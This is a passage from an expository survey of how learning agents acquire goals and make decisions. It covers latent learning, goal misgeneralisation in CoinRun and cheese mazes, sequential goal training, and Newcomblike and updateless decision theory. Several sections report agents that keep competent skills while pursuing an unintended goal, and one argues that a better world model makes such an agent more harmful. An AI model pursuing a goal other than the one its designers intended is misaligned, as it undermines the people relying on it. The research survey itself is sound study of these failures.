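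*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also studies people, using the internal workings of language models to search for better theories of human choice. The researchers compared candidate theories on two-step data from two datasets, one of 206 people and one of 100. In one candidate theory, the balance between planning and cached values shifts with fatigue, which is estimated from a person's recent lapses.

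Testing how a language model itself learns is harder, because the prompt can contain the full record of past choices and rewards, as it often does in slot-machine tasks. The model may then work out the answer from that record, whatever its weights contain. To find out what training put into the weights, a researcher has to leave the relevant facts out of the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues ran a set of latent-learning tests on networks they trained from scratch. One test used codebooks, each of which translates 40 symbols into others. The training text gave the complete definition of every codebook and many examples of encoded messages, but for some codebooks, certain symbols never appeared in the messages. After training, the network could reproduce the definitions. It could also encode messages with the unused symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but it scored close to zero without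 it. Similarly, a network that had learned "X contains Y" could not supply the reverse statement unless the original was in the prompt.

The codebook network failed differently from the Q-learner in the lever box, which never stored what the lever produced. The network had stored the definition and could produce it on request, but could not use it in a task that required it indirectly. Simple association explains some apparent successes. On a dataset closer to ordinary language, networks did fairly well on reversals as long as related things shared attributes, so that a network could guess that eagles have wings from their association with birds. They did worse when the researchers reduced such cues.

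The maze test follows Tolman more closely. Each maze contained 20 objects, of which 15 served as goals during training. The agent passed the other five many times but never had to go to them in that maze. Some agents learned from images by reinforcement, and others learned by imitating the best routes in a text version. Training also required them to reconstruct or predict what they observed, which encouraged recording the objects they passed. Both kinds of agent were still much worse at reaching the other five objects than at reaching familiar goals from new starting points.

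Lampinen and colleagues then gave the networks a form of episodic memory by placing relevant past episodes in the context, usually among irrelevant ones. The networks then performed very well on the codebooks and reversals. They also improved in the mazes, but still did much worse than on the trained goals. The system always supplied a relevant episode, so these results show how much memory could help if it never failed to find one. The networks also had to learn how to use the retrieved episodes. When the researchers removed training documents that stated a relation in both directions, the network with memory answered only about 12% of the new reversals correctly, even with the relevant episode in its context.

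## Maze agents that pursue an old goal in a new maze

Lampinen and colleagues' networks often failed to reach objects they had never had to visit. Other agents navigate an unfamiliar maze easily but go to the wrong place. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on many different automatically generated levels, so that memorising a route would not help. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

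The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They did pick up some coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and also tested their agent with an invisible coin. It earned almost the same reward as it did with a visible one, so it had probably been collecting coins by accident.

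Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation if the system still has the abilities that the intended task needs but behaves as if it were performing a different task. They provisionally define a system as having an ability if it needs only a little further tuning to perform well, compared with learning from scratch. They don't require it to have an internal goal or a desire. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation excludes an agent that gets stuck when the experimenters flip its view upside down. It also excludes cases in which the designers rewarded the wrong thing, which did not happen in CoinRun.

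### How much variety is enough

During training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward, so the agents' experience did not favor learning one over the other. Here the identification problem affects what the agent learns as well as what an observer can infer. More varied training levels reduce the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of their training levels. In the replication, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected them wherever they were.

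But 2% is not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a simple bound. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere, but is otherwise perfect, has an average return at most α below the best possible. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible average, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at an agent with the wrong goal.

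In one experiment, a simulated mouse had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and moving it off the dish in 1% of the levels was enough to stop the mouse from pursuing the dish.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible in that level. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it is trained on more of those levels. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In experiments, the strongest version, which calculated the best possible return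 exactly, led the mouse to the cheese even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the cheese from the corner. When the method had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a more complicated maze with keys and chests. The method also requires that designers can generate the unusual levels and reward the agent correctly in them.

### Wanting the end or expecting the coin

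An agent that runs past a coin to the end of the level may want to reach the end. It may instead want the coin and expect to find it at the end, because it has never found one anywhere else. Or it may tend to move right without any expectation about what follows. The last is a serious possibility because Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a model-free method.

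Experimenters could tell these apart by adapting the devaluation tests used on rats. After the agent's initial training, they could train it in a separate room until it learned that coins were now worthless. They would then return it to the start of an ordinary level, with the coin out of view and no further training. They could also build a mirrored level, with the start on the right and the end on the left.

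| What the agent learned | After coins become worthless | In a mirrored level |
|---|---|---|
| To want the coin and expect it at the end | Has no reason to run | Runs left |
| To want the end of the level | Runs right | Runs left |
| To move right, whatever follows | Runs right | Runs right |

These predictions assume that the agent recognises a mirrored level as mirrored, and that training in the separate room changes only the value of coins. Neither assumption is certain to hold for a neural network. The published CoinRun experiments do not include this pair of tests, but some of their results are relevant.

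PPO trains an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Using 950 images from different stages of the levels, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, leaving the place that the critic rated highest. The actor was therefore not seeking the wall. Its goal might have been to get as far right as possible, or it might only have had a habit of moving right. An agent that expected a coin and didn't find one might also have kept looking, so the result does not rule out a mistaken belief about where the coin was.

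Another of their tasks looks more like a devaluation test. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. An agent planning to open chests would have left the surplus keys alone. This one behaved more like an overtrained rat, as if keys had acquired a value of their own. Its task was harder than the rats', though, because it had to work out from the layout that the extra keys were useless, whereas the rats had already tasted the bad food.

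Shah and colleagues describe an agent that persisted in a mistake despite direct evidence of it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. When the experimenters substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent kept following, although it incurred penalties and could observe them. It may have preferred following for its own sake, or it may have believed that partners were reliable and never learned to treat a penalty as evidence against them, because its training partners had always been right. Tests of this kind can't distinguish a preference from a belief that no evidence can shift, because both produce the same behaviour.

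Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, come closest to separating the two readings, because they looked inside the agent. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top right 5 × 5 corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the old corner. They found 11 channels about halfway through the network that tracked the cheese's actual location. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly correspond to positions in the maze.

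To check that these channels mattered, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely action at the point where the two routes split changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. Raising a single value in one channel, out of 32,768 values at that layer, often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze.

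So the network registered the cheese's location but sometimes headed for the corner anyway. This counts against the simplest belief-based explanation, that it went to the corner because it believed the cheese was there. It does not show that the network wanted two things in the way a person might. The channels could represent either where the cheese is or how attractive each place is, and raising a value in them would redirect the network in both cases.

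The pattern of choices doesn't look much like planning either. Across about 5,000 mazes the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would, using three distances. One of these was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after accounting for the length of the path. A planner would go by the length of the path, but this network was more likely to go for cheese that was close by, even on the other side of a wall.

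### A better model in the service of the wrong goal

Improving an agent's model of its situation should help when a poor model causes its failures, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that it could do harm when the fault lies in what the agent values. They consider a model-based planner that learns a transition model, which predicts where actions lead, and a reward model, which predicts what each state earns. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model makes the planner more competent at reaching the wrong states.

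Suppose, for example, that a planner's reward model assigns value only to the end of the level, and that each visit there is a loss of 5 for its designers. With a poor transition model, the planner falls into pits and reaches the end in three levels out of ten, for an average loss of 1.5. With a good one, it reaches the end in nine out of ten, and the average loss rises to 4.5. The sphere-visiting agent shows the danger of competence, though not of planning. When it skilfully followed the bad partner, it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

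The argument depends on the reward model staying wrong while the transition model improves. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where better beliefs do help.

This 2025 work concerns planners that propose their own targets and estimate whether each is feasible. Correcting false beliefs about feasibility makes such a planner more competent and less likely to favour a problematic target. More accurate beliefs remove targets that looked attractive only because the agent was wrong about what it could reach. But the end of a CoinRun level is reachable, so accurate beliefs would not steer an agent away from it.

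### Training on one goal and then another

The agents described so far had a single goal throughout training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when an agent learns one goal and then another. They used PPO to train convolutional networks to move through randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that did not reach it. An episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the object.

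Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one for each red or black object, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They trained a further 190 agents with a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward, bringing the total to 298. They also report 190 distinct training pipelines, the same as the number of agents trained with a distractor.

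Each test maze held two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. Adding a new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects, or 276 pairs, and each agent faced every pair 100 times. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between such pairs, so they might have behaved erratically.

Each agent's choices fitted a single scale fairly well. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. In this system, the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C about 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent chose the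 higher-scoring object more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

The agents generally followed shape more than colour. Cross was the strongest feature, and black, also the colour of the walls, was the weakest. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference in an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

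An agent's first goal still affected its choices after the second stage of training. One agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward in the second stage. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal still scored much higher than in comparable agents that never trained on them.

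When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent that learned to find a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This made the order of the goals matter, and crosses often scored much lower if they came second. The effect resembles what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the reward. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

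### Predicting preferences from the training history

To explain these results, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients, which simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by its colour and shape, written as a list φ of ten entries (four colours and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest.
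2. Give the simulated agent ten changeable numbers, w. A fixed table S, the saliency matrix, converts them into a value for each feature, and the value V of an object is the sum for its colour and shape, V = φ · Sw.
3. Convert the goal's value into the probability that the agent reaches it, p = e^V / (1 + e^V).
4. Simulate a training stage by adjusting w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases p + τ × h(p). Here h(p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and τ sets how much weight that gets. Start the second stage from the w that the first one produced.
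5. Predict the agent's choice between two objects by giving each a weight of e^V, giving "neither" a weight of 1, and dividing each weight by the total.

All the simulated agents share the same S, τ and starting value for w, which together contain 57 numbers. The researchers adjust these numbers until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible.

The unpredictability term keeps values from growing without limit. Without a distractor, the simulated training stops changing w once the goal is worth 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, this is a value of about 1.43, or an 81% chance of reaching the goal. Run to completion, a stage changes w as follows:

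w_new = w_old + (1/τ − V_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² × Sᵀφ

V_old is the goal's value at the start of the stage. The formula gives the smallest change to w that raises the goal to the required value, so parts of w that the new goal does not involve tend to stay the same.

In a simplified example that reproduces the main findings, every value starts at 0, training stops when the goal is worth 1.5, and features do not affect one another. Each stage then divides the required increase in value between the goal's colour and shape in proportion to their saliency. Cross has a saliency of 8, and red and diamond have 4 each, which are close to the fitted values.

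An agent that trains on a red diamond ends with 0.75 for red and 0.75 for diamond. If it then trains on a red cross, that object is already worth 0.75 because it is red, so training only has to add another 0.75. Cross gains two thirds of this, or 0.5, and red gains the remaining 0.25.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
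| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

An agent trained on the red diamond and then the red cross still values diamonds as much as it did after the first stage. Compared with an agent trained only on the red cross, it values red more and crosses half as much. The order of training also determines which shape the agent prefers. Given a diamond and a cross in a new colour worth 0, an agent trained on the red diamond first should reach the diamond 44% of the time and the cross 35%. An agent trained on the red cross first should reach the cross 51% of the time and the diamond 31%. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, neither stage would have affected the other, and the order would have made no difference.

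The full method also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young compared it with simpler versions, using a loss that is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. The last column of the table shows how often each version picked the more popular of the two objects, excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither.

| Version | Loss, fitted to all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Correct object |
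|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 78.6% |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 | 75.3% |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 | 71.7% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The loss was almost the same, at 0.153, on held-out training pipelines, so the method was not just memorising the agents it was fitted to. The middle column is more impressive, because there the method could predict much of what a second stage does without having seen one. An agent's earlier goals matter, since the version that uses only the last goal does much worse. The order of the goals matters less than the individual cases suggest, and ignoring it reduces overall accuracy very little. The loss could fall to 0.125 if the values were fitted directly to each agent's choices, while still adding up over colour and shape.

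Brown and Young want to understand how successive stages of training affect the most advanced AI systems, including language models that generalise badly after fine-tuning. Their evidence, however, comes from toy mazes. They used one training algorithm and one kind of network, with at most two training stages, and ran each pipeline only once. The preference for shapes probably reflects a known bias of convolutional networks. The assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values suits objects with a colour and a shape, but many goals are harder to split into separate features.

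Their definition of a preference is also narrow, since it records only which object the agent reaches first. The resulting ranking could depend on how easily the network detects an object as well as on how much it values reaching it. Black objects, for example, may have ranked low because they looked like walls. Researchers could test this by looking for channels that track the black objects, as Mini and colleagues did for the cheese, and checking whether the network detects the objects it passes by.

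## Learners whose payoffs depend on how they are predicted to choose

Some environments respond to an agent's tendencies, unlike a CoinRun level, where the coin stays in place whatever the agent tends to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that lets each of its self-driving cars pick a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the extra travel time. The company then makes every car careful. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and begin to cut in front of them, so journeys take much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment didn't measure the effect of a reputation for careful driving, because each car's style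 was random.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about a simpler case since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). A very accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing.

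Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best consequences. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes, and taking both always yields $1,000 more, so the theory recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the agent's situation. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who one-box get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and agents who two-box get an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so this theory recommends one-boxing. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports that philosophers still disagree about which theory is right after decades of debate.

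A learning agent can start without either theory, play many times and use its winnings to adjust the score it gives each choice. The behavior it learns depends on exactly what the predictor predicts.

### When the predictor knows the policy

Bell and colleagues study a predictor that knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of its random draw. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent happens to take this time. With the usual sums of money, the expected returns are

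one-boxing: 1,000,000 × p

two-boxing: 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

the policy as a whole: 1,000 + 999,000 × p

Two-boxing earns 1,000 more than one-boxing at every value of p, but the return on the whole policy rises with p. An agent that always one-boxes earns 1,000,000 a round, and one that always two-boxes earns 1,000.

A Q-learner scores actions rather than policies, so only the difference of 1,000 affects it. Suppose it chooses using the softmax rule, which favours higher-scoring actions more strongly as a number called the temperature falls. With two actions whose scores differ by 1,000, it chooses the lower-scoring one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(1,000/temperature)). The table gives the point at which the scores are accurate for the policy they produce.

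| Temperature | Chance of one-boxing | Score for one-boxing | Score for two-boxing | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47.5% | 475,000 | 476,000 | 475,500 |
| 1,000 | 26.9% | 268,900 | 269,900 | 269,700 |
| 200 | 0.7% | 6,700 | 7,700 | 7,700 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Designers normally lower the temperature during training so that the agent makes better use of what it has learned. Here, the agent loses almost all of its payoff as a result. Its scores are correct at each stage, and two-boxing is the better action given its current policy, but each step towards two-boxing lowers the value of both actions.

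### Policies on which a learner can settle

Bell and colleagues prove a general result about such environments. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, what happens next depends on the situation and the action. In a Newcomblike decision process, it can also depend on the agent's policy π, so they write the expected return from an action a under that policy as q_π(a).

A policy π is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest value q_π of those available. An agent that follows π and knows these values therefore has no reason to depart from it. Always two-boxing meets this condition, but always one-boxing does not, because an agent with that policy would get 1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

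If a value-based learner's policy settles, it settles on a strongly ratifiable policy. The proof of this theorem assumes that the agent eventually almost always takes an action with the highest or nearly the highest score, and that its scores become accurate if its policy settles. Suppose the agent settles on a policy that still takes some action b, although another action c is worth more under that policy. The scores become accurate, so c eventually scores higher than b by a definite margin. The agent must then stop taking b, which contradicts the supposition. Q-learning meets the accuracy condition if the agent keeps trying every action, its learning rates are suitable, and returns change smoothly with the policy.

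An agent that stops exploring never discovers the extra 1,000 and may one-box forever. For such agents, Bell and colleagues prove only that the policy must be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition.

In some environments, even an agent that stops exploring can't settle on the best policy. In one of their examples, an agent takes the first of two actions with probability p and receives

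first action: 1 − 100 × (p − ½)²

second action: −100 × (p − ½)²

Both actions lose value as the agent becomes more predictable, but the first is always worth 1 more than the second. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505, which gives an average return of 0.5025. A learner cannot settle on this policy because the two actions are never equally good. If it settles at all, it settles on a single action and receives −24 for the first or −25 for the second.

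A ratifiable policy is not always bad for the agent. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who has predicted the man's policy, waits in the city where he expects to find him. The man's best policy is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the only ratifiable one. In other cases, the outcome depends on luck. For example, an agent might play a game against an opponent with the same policy, where each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, so a learner may settle on B despite its lower payoff.

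A learner may also never settle. An ε-greedy agent takes its highest-scoring action except for an occasional random try, so it can't learn to choose each city half the time. Softmax agents can mix their actions. In a version of the Damascus problem that favours Aleppo, they reliably learned the best policy, which is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, if the temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which softmax agents almost surely never settle. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to take each action a third of the time, and an agent close to that policy learns to move away from it.

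Failing to settle on a policy can even help an ε-greedy agent in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent has a learning rate of 0.5, explores very rarely, and currently favours one-boxing, so the box is almost always full. When it occasionally tries two-boxing, it finds a full box then too, and these returns eventually lift the score for two-boxing just above 1,000,000. The agent switches, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the next return of 1,000 cuts that score to about 500,000. The agent goes back to one-boxing, and now needs nine more tries at two-boxing with a full box before it switches again. It could therefore one-box nearly all the time. The theorem of Bell and colleagues allows this because it limits only the policies a learner can settle on, and this agent keeps switching. The conditions they derive for long-run frequencies allow it too.

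### When the predictor tracks the action

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way that escapes prediction. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the expected return depends only on the action. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a Q-learner's score approaches 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, so it learns to one-box.

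A Q-learner might therefore two-box in one laboratory and one-box in another. This difference would not reflect a change in its beliefs about causation, because it has no such beliefs and no model of the predictor. A model-based learner facing the action-tracking predictor would also one-box, because it would count what followed each action and estimate that one-boxing leads to a full box 99% of the time. A causal decision theorist would say that the learner has mistaken a correlation for an effect, but the estimate is still a correct forecast of what the learner will find in the box.

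The Q-learner's lack of a model lowers its payoff when the predictor changes. Suppose the experimenters tell an agent that the accurate predictor has retired and that a coin toss now decides whether the box is full. An agent with a model of the predictor could start two-boxing immediately. The Q-learner keeps one-boxing because an announcement doesn't change its cached values, though it loses only 1,000 a round by doing so.

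The reverse change is far more expensive. Suppose a Q-learner has settled on two-boxing with a predictor that reads its policy, then meets one that tracks its actions with 99% accuracy. It loses $979,000 a round until it happens to try one-boxing. If it explores in one round out of a hundred, that takes about a hundred rounds on average and costs it nearly $100 million, while a planner that believed the announcement would lose nothing.

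Scoring policies instead of actions solves part of the problem. An agent that tried "always one-box" for a while and then "always two-box" would record 1,000,000 for the first and 1,000 for the second, even if the predictor reads policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores whole policies (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). They put 1 in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one, and varied the accuracy of a predictor that reads the policy. The agent one-boxed when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, which is the best it could do.

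Aryal and colleagues' agent is designed to plan for the worst case when it has no basis for assigning probabilities. This test didn't exercise that feature, because the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the only remaining uncertainty had known probabilities. The agent succeeded because it evaluated policies and had a correct model. The test doesn't show that such an agent could learn what kind of predictor it faces.

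### How the rule for reward decides the matter

So far the agent's reward has been the money in the boxes, but in practice a person or a program often assigns the reward after judging how well the agent has done. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that maximises the score it gets from such an overseer. The overseer may use evidential or causal reasoning to estimate how much good the action did, and the agent may use either to work out how to get the highest score. Oesterheld asks whose decision theory determines the agent's choice when the two differ.

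Whether the agent's choice follows its own decision theory or the overseer's depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time and the overseer sees how much money the agent received. She learns nothing more from the action, so she gives the same reward whether she reasons evidentially or causally. The choice therefore depends on the agent's theory. An agent that reasons evidentially expects 900,000 from one-boxing and 101,000 from two-boxing, so it one-boxes. An agent that reasons causally expects 1,000 more from two-boxing, so it two-boxes.

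Now suppose somebody secretly invests the money on the agent's behalf, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An overseer who reasons evidentially rewards one-boxing with 900,000 and two-boxing with 101,000. One who reasons causally, and thinks the opaque box was as likely to be full as empty, rewards one-boxing with 500,000 and two-boxing with 501,000. The agent's action now determines its reward directly, so evidential and causal agents alike take whichever action the overseer's theory scores higher.

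Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent's choices should have her assign rewards before she makes new observations of the world. This makes the rewards less accurate and may slow down learning. His proof covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of its situation, and he leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes real reinforcement learners.

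If the overseer sees only the action, each action has its own average reward, and a Q-learner learns to take the one with the higher average. If she bases the reward on the money she observes, the agent's behaviour depends on whether the predictor tracks its policy or its actions. So an observer who sees a reward-seeking system one-box can't conclude that it reasons evidentially, because it may have no decision theory and simply have learned to do what an overseer rewards.

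### Agents that treat their own choices as evidence

Unlike a Q-learner, an agent that predicts its own behaviour can learn something from a choice before it sees the result. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory of embedded Bayesian agents, which treat themselves as part of the world they are trying to predict. Such an agent assigns probabilities to whole universes, each containing the agent as well as its surroundings. When it considers taking an action a after a history h, it adjusts the probability w of each universe λ by Bayes' rule:

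w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here λ(a | h) is the probability that the agent would take the action in that universe, and ρ(a | h) is the average of these probabilities over all universes, weighted by w. The agent then uses the adjusted probabilities to predict the results of the action.

Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent assigns a probability of 0.45 to universes in which both copies cooperate, 0.45 to those in which both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. If it cooperates, the probability that the other copy also cooperates is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. If it defects, that probability is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 for defecting, so the agent cooperates.

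A conventional Bayesian agent treats its own choice as separate from the world it is predicting. It puts the chance that its twin cooperates at 0.5 whether it cooperates or defects itself, so it defects, because defecting has an expected payoff of 3 and cooperating only 1.5. Predicting its own actions isn't enough to change this. Self-AIXI, an earlier theoretical agent, predicts its own behaviour but keeps that prediction separate from its model of the environment, so its choice gives it no information about its twin.

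Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly because it makes this kind of cooperation possible. They also argue that it suits current AI models, which estimate what is likely to follow a given sequence and can't easily represent an intervention from outside. They show that their agents' predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among those the agents consider. To meet this condition in general, they define an idealised agent that considers every computable universe.

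The reasoning depends on how similar the two agents are. If the twin's choice is unrelated to the agent's and the twin usually defects, an agent that trusts the figure of 0.9 will cooperate and usually get nothing. The agent must also be somewhat unsure of what it will do. If it gives an action zero probability, it can't use Bayes' rule to work out what taking that action would indicate about the twin.

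An agent can also lose evidence by knowing too much about itself. Suppose it is certain that it chooses at random and one-boxes with probability 0.9, and it faces the predictor that reads policies. The box is full with probability 0.9 whichever choice the agent draws, so the draw is no evidence about the box's contents, and two-boxing again looks better by 1,000. The agent sees the advantage of one-boxing only if it compares whole policies.

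### Keeping to a plan after the news arrives

An updateless agent compares whole policies and picks the one with the highest expected utility under the probabilities it had at the outset. It does not re-evaluate that policy with the beliefs it acquires later, but the policy can still prescribe different actions for different observations.

Nesov devised the standard test in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for $100. You will never meet Omega again.

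Before the toss, a plan to pay after tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth $0. After tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. An agent that re-evaluates its options with its new beliefs therefore refuses, and Omega, predicting this, would have given it nothing after heads. An updateless agent pays because it follows the plan that had the highest expected value before the toss.

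The updateless agent knows that the coin landed tails. Its belief has changed as much as any other agent's would, and it wants money as much as before, but it still ranks its options the same way. In the estuary example, by contrast, a change of belief was enough to make Bea choose the ferry again. An observer who saw an updateless agent pay and inferred that it still hoped for heads would be wrong about its beliefs.

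The usual objection to paying is that it benefits no one who exists after the toss. *Counterfactual Mugging* grants that paying seems absurd at that point, and that an agent who had known about the offer could have settled the matter by committing in advance. The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the payment as something like cooperation with one's past self, rather than justifying it as the best choice now available. This may make paying easier to accept, but on this view a person who feels no obligation to her past self has no other reason to pay.

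A second difficulty is choosing the prior. One reader of Nesov's post imagined No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let q be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A plan to pay is then worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and a plan to refuse is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. The updateless agent is supposed to use the probabilities it had before Omega appeared, even though most people would put q far lower once they had met Omega. If the agent had no sensible estimate of q beforehand, the theory gives it little guidance.

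### Possibilities missing from the plan

The problem is worse if the agent had never conceived of an important possibility. Like the diner who had never heard of turmeric, the agent has no prior probability for that possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of new possibilities. They worry that advanced AI systems may rush to commit before their rivals do, and so make commitments while important possibilities are still missing from their priors.

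Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who moves first but predicts her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent swerves if he predicts that she will dare whatever he does, and dares if he predicts that she would swerve if he dared. Alice therefore adopts a policy of always daring and expects 0.

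She has overlooked crazy opponents, who dare whatever her policy is. When her opponent unexpectedly dares, she realizes that he might be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores this possibility and keeps to the plan. An open-minded one asks what prior probability she should have given to crazy opponents, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If the probability is c, a policy of always daring is worth −10 × c, because normal opponents would swerve. A policy of swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1, because both kinds of opponent would then dare. So the open-minded agent swerves if c is above 1/10.

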